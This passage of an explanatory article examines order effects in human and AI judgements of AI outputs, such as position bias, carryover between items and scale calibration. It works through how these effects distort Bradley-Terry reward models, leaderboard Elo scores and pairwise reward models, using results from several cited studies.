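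The actual shares, from panel A to panel D, were 24.1, 23.2, 24.1 and 28.6%. Only panel D differed reliably from panel A, with odds of being ranked best that were 1.19 times as high (0.17 in log-odds, p = 0.006). With two equally good models, people should prefer the one in panel D to the one in panel A about 54% of the time.

This effect is small but not negligible. One of the four models had extra training on people's earlier ratings, including each person's own, and its odds of coming first were 1.7 times those of the model without that training. Moving from panel A to panel D changed the log-odds by about a third as much as that training did. People also tended to prefer models that wrote more, and the change of panel had about as large an effect as 125 extra characters of text.

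People chose which model to talk to first and how long to spend on each, so the panels' positions don't show the order in which they read the responses. Kirk and colleagues think the lean may come from how readers of left-to-right languages spread their attention across a screen. But if most people worked from left to right, they reached panel D last, and the lean could equally be a recency effect.

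The researchers recorded which model each person spoke to first, so one could check whether that model did worse than its panel alone would predict. But people probably started with the model whose first reply they liked best, which would confound the comparison. The nearly equal shares of panels A, B and C also do not rule out recency weighting, because it can help good responses and hurt bad ones by the same amount.

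### Order, or better models?

The 2024 *HelpSteer2-Preference* data lean the same way. Wang and colleagues report that response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and response 1 won 36.5%. In the rest, the raters' marks averaged out to zero. Response 2 therefore won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, or 0.13 in log-odds. There were more than 7,000 such tasks, so the margin of error is only about 1.2 percentage points, and chance does not explain the difference.

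Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Raters may have favoured the response they saw later, or stronger models may have written response 2 more often. They could not tell which was right, because each pair appeared in only one order.

Most of the gap comes from close calls. Raters judged response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and response 1 in 14.8%, while they preferred response 2 by a larger margin in 23.1% and response 1 in 21.7%. We might expect this if raters who saw no real difference, and weren't allowed to declare a tie, tended to pick the response they had just read.

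However, the lean also appears in the helpfulness scores that raters gave before they compared the responses. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and response 1 in 33.9%. Raters could give both responses the same score, so the missing tie option can't fully explain the lean. The scores are consistent with response 2 being better more often, but raters could see both responses while scoring, so order could have affected the scores too.

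If order caused the whole gap, it changed the winner in about 3% of the pairs, or roughly 230 of the 7,118 that Wang and colleagues kept for training and validation. The true share could be higher. If stronger models appeared first more often, the order effect would have to be larger than 0.13 to produce the same gap.

### The same pair in both orders

Showing people the same pair of answers in both orders separates the effect of order from the effect of quality. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with 75 crowd workers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They picked 25 questions at random from a pool of 50, of which half were yes-or-no questions (such as whether basil can cause an overdose of vitamin D) and half called for longer explanations. For each question, they drew 15 random pairs of AI answers, and three workers judged all 15 in both orders,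 which makes 2,250 judgements. Workers also saw a reference answer.

This test is more useful than most because the researchers controlled which answer workers were asked to read first. The answers were hidden behind buttons, and the instructions told workers to open answer A and then answer B. Workers could presumably look again afterward.

Koo and colleagues count a judgement as biased if the worker chose the same position in both orders, and they report a share of 20% for people. This figure is hard to interpret because someone flipping a coin would choose the first position twice for 25% of pairs and the second position twice for another 25%. The 20% could come entirely from careless choices and pairs of similar quality.

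To measure the order effect itself, we need both shares. If f is the share of pairs where the worker chose the first position twice, and l is the share where the worker chose the second position twice, then

share of all choices that went to the first position = (1 + f − l) / 2

The published 0.20 appears to be the larger of the two shares. The smaller one could be anything from 0 to 0.20, so the favoured position won between 50% and 60% of the time. That range runs from no order effect to one more than twice as large as in *PRISM-X*.

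Koo and colleagues conclude that people were less biased than Vicuna, an early open chatbot, which had a share of 0.32. But Vicuna's other share was 0.17, so it chose the first position 57.5% of the time, which is within the possible range for people. People changed their minds less often than Vicuna when the order changed, but it is not clear that they favoured one position any less.

The test may also have underestimated the effect, because each worker saw both versions of a pair in the same set of 30, and anyone who recognised a pair could have repeated their earlier answer.

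A much larger lean appears in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. People compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Excluding ties, they preferred response A in 58–64% of judgements on every criterion except safety, where the preferred response varied by language. One annotator labelled each pair and someone else then reviewed the labels, so we can't tell from these figures whether people would have chosen differently with the order reversed. The lean would arise without any order effect if the better models tended to be response A.

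The table puts the four sets of results on the same scale. All of them are about AI outputs.

| Data | What people compared | What else could explain the lean | Wins for the favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Conversations with four models | Little, since positions were random | 54% (panel D against panel A) |
| Wang and colleagues | Two responses | Stronger models in second place | 53% (response 2) |
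| Koo and colleagues | Two answers to a question | Nothing, but the size is uncertain | 50–60% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Two responses, on four criteria | Stronger models in first place | 58–64% (response A) |

The first row deserves the most weight. It suggests that a response's position affects people's ratings only slightly, and mostly when the responses are close in quality.

### AI judges vary more

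Position bias in AI judges ranges from almost none to very large. Mikhailov and colleagues gave their pairs to twelve AI judges in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the response shown first both times in 45.7% of cases and the one shown second both times in 3.5%. The figures were 2.2% and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.2% and 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These judges could declare ties, which probably reduced the order effect. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) made four AI judges pick a winner between two summaries, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

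The favoured position also varies. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in AI responses, most of the eight judges leaned towards the second version, and only GPT-5.4 showed no reliable lean. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate their human participants, and it strongly favoured earlier positions. When ranking its own conversations, it ranked the model in position A first in 44.9% of trials and the model in position D first in 7.2%. The human participants had the opposite bias, but it was much weaker.

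*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The human result may not be good evidence that people have no position bias. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people voted, the split would be roughly even whatever bias the voters had.

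### How one item can affect the next

Carryover can push scores in different directions. A rater who has just read a terrible answer to another question might score a mediocre answer to the bread question higher or lower as a result.

Contrast would make the mediocre answer look better than it is. Assimilation would make it look worse, because the rater starts from the low score they just gave and doesn't adjust far enough. Scale calibration happens more slowly, as the rater learns what counts as good or bad in this batch. Until then, they may keep their scores near the middle in case something much better or worse comes along.

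Raters sometimes notice order effects themselves. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, asked people to score texts for subjectivity from 0 to 100. One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. This is a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression, and the texts were web pages and news articles rather than AI outputs.

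Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in existing data with a regression:

current score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × reference score + noise

The reference score stands for the item's true quality, as judged by experts or by the average of many workers. If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means scores drift towards the previous score, as in assimilation. A negative β₁ could mean contrast or the gambler's fallacy, where someone who has just answered "false" several times feels that a "true" is due.

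### Scores for machine translations

The most relevant of these data are scores for Spanish-to-English machine translations from systems entered in a 2013 competition, although these translations are not much like a modern chatbot's answers. Workers scored sets of 100 translations on a sliding scale. Each set included repeats and deliberately damaged translations, and the scores for these helped to sort the workers into good, moderate and bad.

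The table gives β₁ for each group. The researchers first put all the workers' scores on a common scale, so a β₁ of 0.03 means that when the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the current score was 0.03 standard deviations higher.

| Part of the set | Good workers | Moderate workers | Bad workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
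| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |
| Whole set | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.192 |

The drift is positive and small for competent workers, and it shrinks as they rate more items, perhaps because they settle on a scale. The much larger drift for bad workers may not reflect assimilation at all, since someone who barely moves the slider from one item to the next would produce the same pattern.

Mathur and colleagues also compared the scores of translations that followed a good one with the scores of those that followed a bad one. With one worker's score per translation, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced it only to 0.12. Averaging did not remove the gap because everyone who scored a set saw it in the same order, so they shared the same carryover.

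These gaps are larger than the regression predicts. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, those in the top third average about 2.2 standard deviations above those in the bottom third, so a β₁ of 0.03 predicts a gap of only about 0.07. The regression probably underestimates the effect. Its reference score is an average over workers who all saw the same order, so it treats the carryover they share as true quality. But the simple comparison may overestimate the effect, because it doesn't adjust for quality, and the translations that followed good ones may have been slightly better by chance. The true effect is probably between the two estimates.

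Either way, the effect is small compared with ordinary disagreement about a translation. Mathur and colleagues expect it to average out when researchers compare whole translation systems, since the order of the systems was random. But the scores for individual translations, which a reward model would learn from, remain biased.

### Yes-or-no labels

The same researchers found carryover in the opposite direction when workers chose between two labels. These items were pairs of human-written sentences. In one task, workers said whether the second sentence followed from the first, and in the other, which of two events happened first.

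Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 in log-odds for the first task and −0.567 for the second. If a worker has a 50% chance of giving a label when their previous answer was the other label, that chance falls to 46% in the first task and 36% in the second when their previous answer was the same label.

The drop to 36% is large and was highly significant. It did not appear when the researchers included all the workers. They think this is because some workers gave every item the same label, which hides any tendency to alternate.

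A rater who compares AI responses also gives a series of two-way answers. After choosing response 1 four times in a row, they may start to feel that it's response 2's turn. Counting wins by position wouldn't reveal this, because the extra choices for each side would balance out even though some of the labels would be wrong. Nobody tested this with the sentence data, and comparing two long responses may leave less room for such guesses than answering a quick yes-or-no question.

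In a third kind of data, workers scored news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, and their scores showed no clear carryover. For workers whose scores matched the experts' reasonably well, β₁ was −0.01. Workers scored several emotions for each headline, so other judgements came between one anger score and the next, which may have weakened any carryover.

### Learning the scale

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied scale calibration with a task that left little room for differences of taste. They showed 240 online workers five circles, one at a time, and asked how large each was compared with the whole set. Workers chose one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%, and could not go back. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

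Scores were closer together early in the sequence. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got higher scores, although the change for the largest was smaller.

Wang and Pananjady propose a simple model of this. If an item is in place t and ranks r among the items seen so far (with 1 as the smallest), then

score = r / (t + 1) + noise

Without noise, the first item always gets a score of 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 or 2/3, and the fifth can get anything from 1/6 to 5/6. The range widens as the worker rates more items, and after very many items the score approaches the item's true percentile. In practice, workers' scores for the first circle did vary with its size. They had seen some shapes in the instructions, and could reasonably assume that no circle would be larger than their screen.

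In a second experiment, fifty workers each scored ten circles on a scale from 1 to 10. Half of them saw five small circles and then five large ones, and the other half saw the same five large ones twice. The first group gave the last five circles an average score of 8.99, while the second group gave the same circles an average of 6.78.

Order effects can even reverse the ranking of two items. In another experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles first, then the three largest, then the second smallest. The model predicts a score of 1/2 for the first circle and 2/6 for the last, even though the last is larger. Only 10 of the 50 workers scored the two correctly. When asked afterwards, 25 remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had still scored them in the wrong order because their scale had shifted.

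These effects would probably be weaker for AI outputs. Wang and Pananjady told workers to judge each circle relative to the set and paid them for accuracy on that basis. Raters of AI outputs often have written descriptions of what each score means, and they may work for weeks, whereas these workers rated only five items. Wang and Pananjady note that full-time essay graders gradually develop a good sense of the range.

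Even experienced raters have to recalibrate when the quality of outputs changes, for example when a developer replaces an old model with a much better one. The same score may not reflect the same quality before and after the change. Pairwise comparisons should be less affected, because a shift in the rater's scale applies to both responses and mostly cancels out.

### Does judgement drift over a session?

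Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked at slower changes. They had 908 people label 3,000 human-written tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, in batches of 50. About 15 people labelled each tweet, for a total of 44,550 annotations.

People applied both labels less often as the batch went on. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. For comparison, they labelled roughly 30% of the tweets hateful and a little under 60% offensive.

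Several things could cause this. The labellers may have become tired or bored and stopped looking closely, or early offensive tweets may have made later ones seem mild by contrast. The labellers could also have become better at the task, which would make the later labels more accurate. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue, but their data can't show which explanation is right, because each batch was put in a random order once and everyone who labelled it saw that same order.

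That design also makes the drift less certain. If the tweets late in the batches happened to be a little milder, all 15 people would have labelled them accordingly, and it would look like an order effect. Beck and colleagues mention the possibility that the randomisation failed, but chance could also contribute. Their main regression treats the 44,550 annotations as independent, although the 15 labels for each tweet are correlated.

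A rough correction is possible. Suppose the correlation between two people's labels for the same tweet is 0.4 (an assumed value). The standard errors should then be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.6

The decline in "offensive" labels would remain barely significant (p about 0.03), and the decline in "hateful" labels would not be significant (p about 0.14). The drift may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-values imply.

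Paid raters often judge far more than 50 items in a session, so a real drift could grow larger than the one Beck and colleagues measured, or it could level off. For the translations, the influence of the previous score had mostly faded by the end of 100 items, although that is a different kind of carryover.

### Later votes on Arena

The Arena website, the largest public source of votes on AI outputs, records where each vote came in a session. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers votes from April to July 2025 and analyzes them by their position in the session. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

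Including votes after the first lowered the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and all the Gemini models, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

The task changes after every vote, so this need not be carryover in the voters. The website reveals which models wrote the answers, then picks two new models to continue the conversation. Both receive the previous round's winning answer as part of the conversation. A second vote therefore compares answers to a follow-up question, and the models giving them may be continuing from another model's text. A model could lose more often in later rounds because it is worse at continuing such conversations, even if the voters' standards never change.

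LMArena found some evidence for that explanation. When the previous winner was also a Gemini model, the drop between the first and second vote was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and smaller still for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its analysts conclude that Gemini models do better when the earlier answers come from their own family.

Even this comparison has a problem, because a voter who has just chosen a Gemini answer probably likes the way Gemini models write and may choose another for the same reason. People who stay for a second or third vote may also ask different questions and have different preferences from those who leave after one.

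## What do order effects in the labels do to a reward model?

The effect depends mainly on whether the order is related to the responses themselves. If a computer shuffles the responses, a small position bias nearly cancels out and only slightly reduces precision. If one model's responses usually appear in the favoured position, the reward model learns to prefer that model's style, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

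These conclusions come mostly from the arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment comparing reward models trained on human labels with and without a known order effect.

### A term for position

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, any advantage that comes from order ends up in the scores. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 version gives it a separate term:

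log-odds that response 2 beats response 1 = score of response 2 − score of response 1 + c

The position bias, c, is positive if raters lean towards the second response and negative if they lean towards the first. The same term measures home advantage in sport and the advantage of playing white in chess, according to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025).

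A realistic value for c is 0.13, the lean towards response 2 in Wang and colleagues' data (ln(41.6 / 36.5)). Stronger models may explain some of that lean, but Kirk and colleagues' randomised comparison gave a similar figure of 0.17.

A developer can estimate c only if the data record which response came first. The method is the same as for any other influence that isn't quality. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied it to length and formatting in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The original regression included only a score for each model. Adding terms for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth, because the regression then attributed part of each model's record to style. Adding a constant to the same regression would estimate the lean towards the left or right answer, but the formula LMSYS published doesn't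 include one.

### When the order is random

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in log-odds. Raters with no position bias would choose A 62.2% of the time. If c is 0.13, they choose A 65.2% of the time when it comes second and 59.1% of the time when it comes first. If both orders are equally common, they still choose A 62.2% of the time on average.

The two pushes don't cancel exactly, because each extra step in log-odds adds less probability as a response gets further ahead. A reward model fitted to these choices would therefore learn a slightly smaller gap, 0.498 instead of 0.5.

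The developer needs more labels when the bias is larger. The table repeats the calculation for several values of c, and its last column shows how many more labels the developer would need to measure the gap between two similar responses as precisely as without the bias.

| Position bias (c) | Wins for the favoured position when responses are equal | Average win rate of A | Gap the reward model learns | Extra labels needed |
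|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.2% | 0.50 | None |
| 0.13 | 53% | 62.2% | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.51 | 62% | 61.5% | 0.47 | 14% |
| 1.00 | 73% | 59.8% | 0.40 | 62% |

Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation. It would be fairly harmless if every gap shrank by the same proportion, because the ranking of responses would stay the same. But a large bias shrinks the gaps unevenly. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences averaged over both orders generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. For example, suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the bias c is 1. The averaged log-odds are then 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C, and 1.67 for A over C. The first two add up to 1.60, not 1.67, so no three scores reproduce all three results. When c is 0.13, the mismatch is about 0.001, which is negligible.

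Recency weighting mostly cancels as well, even though a constant like c can't represent it. If A and B have qualities a and b, the weighted comparison becomes

log-odds that A wins = m(a − b) ± h(a + b)

where m is the average of the two weights and h is half the difference between them. The sign is plus when A comes second and minus when it comes first.

With the earlier weights of 0.8 and 1.0, m is 0.9 and h is 0.1. If a is 2 and b is 1.5, the log-odds that A wins are 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 when A comes second and 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 when it comes first, so A wins 69.0% or 52.5% of the time. The average is 60.7%, compared with 61.1% if the ± term were zero. The unequal weights therefore also approximately cancel, but they leave a slightly smaller gap between A and B and make the labels noisier.

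Adding raters doesn't reduce this noise if each pair appears in only one order, but the noise does average out across pairs. Over thousands of pairs, random order helps long responses as often as short ones and cautious responses as often as confident ones, so the order effects give the reward model no consistent pattern to learn.

### When one model always comes second

Suppose a company compares a new model with an equally good old one, and its labelling tool always shows the old model's response first. With c at 0.13, the new model wins about 53% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model without a position term scores it 0.13 higher than the old one.

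On the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use and on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, this is

0.13 × 400 / ln 10 ≈ 23 points

More labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 23 points too high. The error shrinks only if the order becomes more balanced. A model that comes second in a share s of its comparisons gains about (2s − 1) × c. If it comes second 60% of the time, it gains about 0.026, or 5 Elo points.

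When order effects inflate the ratings of a new model's outputs, that model's leaderboard score is too high. A reward model is usually trained on the text without the model's name, so it learns to give higher scores to whatever features of the text distinguish the new model's outputs from the old one's.

Suppose the new model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its responses and the old one in 20%, and raters don't care about lists at all. Only the new model's response has a list in 64% of pairs, and only the old model's does in 4%. When just one response has a list, it is therefore nearly always the second response. Because raters tend to favour the second response, the one with the list wins 52.9% of these pairs. A reward model that scores only lists would fit these labels best by adding about 0.115 to the score of any response with a list.

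Training can then enlarge the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through this for a different bias, the possible influence of stress on raters' choices. They have no measurements, but their algebra applies to any systematic push. Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. If λ is the strength of that penalty and Δr is the error in the reward difference between two responses, then at the ideal end point of training

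odds of the favoured response are multiplied by exp(Δr / λ)

If nothing else about the responses mattered, an error of 0.115 for lists and a penalty of 0.1 would multiply the odds of using a list by about 3.2. A language model that used lists half the time before training would then use them 76% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 in one of their training runs, for which the same formula gives a factor of nearly 100,000. But a weak penalty magnifies real differences in quality just as much. Training then favours whichever response has the highest score, and a bonus of 0.115 for lists changes the outcome only when the responses' scores would otherwise differ by less than that. Small order effects are therefore most likely to show up in matters where the reward model has no strong preference, such as formatting and tone.

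With recency weighting, the new model would gain only on prompts where both models do well, and lose where both do badly. A reward model could then learn to score the new model's style higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones.

### Can the data separate position from quality?

If a new model always comes second to the same other model, and neither appears in any other comparisons, the data can't separate a difference in quality from the effect of position. Cai and colleagues give the exact condition for separating them, and the simplest way to meet it is to show at least one pair in both orders, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the models.

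Even a fixed order can sometimes reveal position bias. Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, always appear in alphabetical order, and the advantage of appearing second, c, is 0.13. B then beats A by 0.13, and C beats B by 0.13. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that C should beat A by 0.26, but C wins by only 0.13, and this mismatch reveals the bias. The method works only if the Bradley-Terry assumption is exactly right, so it is a weak substitute for changing the order. It also fails if every comparison puts an old model first and a new one second, however many models there are, because raising all the new models' scores by the same amount would explain the data equally well.

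Cai and colleagues' model includes a separate position term for each of 21 AI judges, from which they collected more than 410,000 judgements in both orders. The model has no such term for human comparisons, although it uses them as the standard for adjusting the AI judges. If the human labels contain an order effect that doesn't cancel, this method would pass it on.

The unexplained lean in Wang and colleagues' data looks less worrying because it would distort the scores only if raters favour the second response and stronger models also appear second more often. Stronger models would then get some wins from their position rather than their quality. The bias cancels if strong and weak models appear second equally often, and the labels are right if raters have no bias.

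### Reward models that read one response or two

The reward model discussed so far scores each response on its own, so swapping two responses can't change either score. This means the model can't have a position bias, but an order effect in the labels can still distort its scores.

A pairwise reward model takes both responses as input, one after the other, and predicts which is better. It can therefore learn that the second response tends to win. This can be useful if the training data keep the order that the raters saw, because the model can then attribute the bias to position rather than to content, much as the term c does. But it will apply the same bias to new responses unless someone averages its predictions over both orders.

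It isn't clear whether reward models are more accurate when they read both responses at once. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that agreed with human preferences more often when it read both, and that was trained on each pair in both orders to limit the bias. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. Their pairwise models scored at most 90.0, while their Bradley-Terry models, which read one response at a time, scored between 91.5 and 94.1. They suspect that comparing two responses at once is a harder task.

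Some pairwise models have very large position biases. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested five by flipping the order of every pair in six benchmarks (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). On PPE-IFEval, a test of following instructions, RRM-7B was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other. With mixed orders it was right 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing.

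If the correct response always occupied the same position in the original benchmark, these figures mean that RRM-7B chose one position about 73% of the time. In log-odds, its position bias was about 1.0 and its preference for the correct response was only about 0.14. Someone who tested it only with the correct response in the position it favored would have thought it was a decent judge.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, flipping the order of the responses changed accuracy by 22 points for RRM-7B, about 5 and 6 points for two versions of RM-R1, and 2.5 points for an earlier model that writes its own grading criteria. Accuracy changed by only 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM, the new model from Xu and colleagues, who credit this to shuffling the responses during training. That is plausible, but the models differ in many ways, and Xu and colleagues don't report results for a version of Rubric-ARM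 trained without shuffling.

### Where does a learned position bias come from?

It would be natural to assume that pairwise models pick up these biases from raters. In the best-documented case, this can't be the explanation.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects his earlier result. He had trained a small evaluator to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, based on the internal states of a language model as it processed both replies. The human choices came from HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but every test pair had the preferred reply first.

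When Kirin repeated the test in that order, the evaluator's accuracy was 94.9%. When he swapped the replies, it fell to 19.2%. For 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first. When he averaged its scores over the two orders, its accuracy was 64.7%, which is better than chance.

The training program had put the replies in random order, so the preferred reply was no more likely to be first than second, and the training data contained no order bias for the evaluator to copy. The evaluator's bias was largest after the second pass through the training data and had disappeared by the fourth, while accuracy averaged over both orders stayed between 63.7% and 65.3%. The bias looks more like an accident of training than something the evaluator learned from people.

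Kirin had checked for order effects the first time. He swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the original and swapped scores, which should be negative if the evaluator responds to content. But a constant position bias adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the correlation, so this check couldn't detect it.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) also describes a bias that changed during training. Its pairwise reward model favoured the later response after an initial round of fine-tuning, then moved towards an even split on average during reinforcement learning. The split still varied from batch to batch until the developers added a correction for position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the paper uses for comparison, chose the first response about 60% of the time.

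Other results are weaker evidence of the cause. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of AI-generated videos, reports that a pairwise reward model called UniRM changed its preference for 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another when the order changed. The model is therefore inconsistent, but it doesn't necessarily favour either position, because its verdicts on close pairs could vary without such a bias.

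Testing a pairwise reward model for position bias therefore doesn't show whether the raters had that bias. The model may have a position bias that the raters didn't, or the raters' order effect may have changed how it scores content without giving it a position bias.

### Carryover and absolute scores

Reward models can also learn from absolute scores, such as 4 out of 5. This data has no pairs to flip, but carryover from items rated earlier can affect every score.

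One common method is regression, in which training minimises the squared difference between the predicted score and the recorded one. Wang and colleagues trained a model this way to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4, and it did about as well as their best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch (93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench). For any one response, the prediction with the smallest error is the average of the recorded scores. If each score drifts towards the one before it, that average is roughly

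average score = quality + k × average score of the preceding item

where k is the strength of the drift.

If each rater scores the items in a different random order, the average score of the preceding item is about the same for every response, so the last term adds a constant that doesn't change the ranking. But when all raters share one order, as in the translation data of Mathur and colleagues, a response that follows a very good one keeps the benefit no matter how many people score it. Mathur and colleagues expect such scores to cause problems when used to train automatic metrics, which are programs that grade translations and are closely related to reward models.

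A standard formula for correlated data shows how much a shared order costs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it for raters who work under the same conditions. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a shared order produces a correlation of 0.01. Fifteen raters are then worth about 13, which is hardly a loss. But 1,000 raters are worth only 91, and no number of raters is worth more than 100.

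*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) makes the same point about AI judges that read a whole batch of items at once. If every batch uses the same randomly drawn order, the average ratings converge as the number of batches grows, but the values they converge to depend on which order was drawn.

The judges in their experiment did show carryover. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a shuffled order. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could arise without carryover, because after a good proposal, slightly fewer good ones were left in the batch. But the effect also appeared in a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each proposal, for this judge and two others.

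Li and Ding prove that even when each batch has its own random order, simple averages of yes-or-no ratings can give the wrong answer about which of two groups is better. Suppose one group has two items at 0 in log-odds and the other has one at −2 and one at +2. Both groups average 0, and a judge with no carryover would accept half of each. If carryover lowers every item by 0.5, the judge accepts 38% of the first group and 45% of the second, because the same shift reduces the acceptance rate of a borderline item more than that of an obviously good or bad one. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this false difference and makes it look more certain.

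As with comparisons, it helps that a reward model learns from many different items. If the preceding item is random, carryover only adds noise to the labels. The danger is again a pattern in the order. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately lower a translation system's score by always placing its output after a bad one. A careless schedule could do this by accident, for example by always alternating a weak model's responses with those of the model under test.

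The cautious early scores that Wang and Pananjady found can have a similar effect. If one model's responses always come at the start of the session, raters will score its best responses too low and its worst too high. A reward model trained on those scores would learn a smaller difference between good and bad responses in that model's style.

Carryover can have its own term in the statistical model, as position does. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) includes one for people who grade exams and other work. In its model, how strictly a rater judges the current person depends partly on how good the previous one was, and the size and direction of this effect can differ between raters. If some raters move towards the previous score and others away from it, their errors partly cancel even when they all judge in the same order. As with c, estimating the term requires a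 record of who judged what, and in which order.

### The closest experiments

An experiment with an AI judge comes closest to showing what order effects do during training. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using a single AI judge's verdicts and varied only how they asked for them. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, the judge compared every pair, and each image's reward depended on how many comparisons it won.

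In one version, the judge saw each pair once, with the lower-numbered image first. The image shown first won 62.5% of the time, a c of 0.51. The lowest-numbered of the eight images was shown first in all its comparisons and the highest-numbered in none, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the lowest-numbered image to 0.376 for the highest-numbered. The numbering was unrelated to quality, so this version tests order effects as noise.

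The researchers measured success by how often an independent scoring model preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's.

| How the judge compared each pair | Win rate after 200 training steps | Win rate after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Both orders, counting votes | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Both orders, adding up log-odds | 66.4% | 74.3% |

Asking in both orders and adding up the log-odds clearly helped. People also preferred the resulting images to those from the one-order version, in 54.6% of 1,500 judgements (95% interval 50.8 to 58.3%). Most of the gain came from using the strength of the judge's preferences rather than from removing the position bias. Counting votes from both orders also removes the bias, but after 200 steps it improved the win rate by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between training runs. That figure may understate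 the harm from the bias, because vote counting throws away information by treating a pair as a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. Still, the calculated effect of a bias of this size is small when the order is random.

The closest evidence for human labels comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues on their pairwise reward model. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench when they trained it on their preference data plus a flipped copy of every pair, and 86.8 when they left out the flipped copies. They think the flipped copies helped by reducing the effect of the position bias in the data.

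The evidence for this is weak. Flipping also doubles the number of training examples, which might help even if the raters had no bias. The benchmark has 2,985 items, so the choice of items alone gives each score a margin of error of at least one percentage point. The improvement was also uneven, as scores rose 6 points on difficult chat questions but fell 1 point on reasoning.

Even if the explanation is right, flipping the pairs corrects only part of the problem. It stops the reward model from learning that response 2 tends to win, but a response that won only because the rater read it last is still labeled the winner in both the original and the flipped copy.

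## Would varying the source of comparisons remove the bias?

Varying the source of comparisons probably wouldn't remove the bias, at least not in the way the dot experiments suggest. Those experiments tested whether later evidence gets more weight than earlier evidence. The clearest order effect in people who rate AI outputs is a small preference for the response in one position, and giving both responses equal weight wouldn't remove that preference.

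A developer could vary the source by pairing responses from different models, using more raters, giving raters evidence besides the response, or taking comparisons from separate tasks. Some of these changes can reduce order effects, but mainly when they also vary the order.

### How close is the dot task to rating?

The two-pulse task resembles judging a single response more than it resembles comparing two.

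| | Two pulses of dots | Judging one response | Comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence is about | One question | One response | Two responses |
| How earlier and later evidence relate | They always support the same answer | They may agree or conflict | Good points in each support opposite answers |
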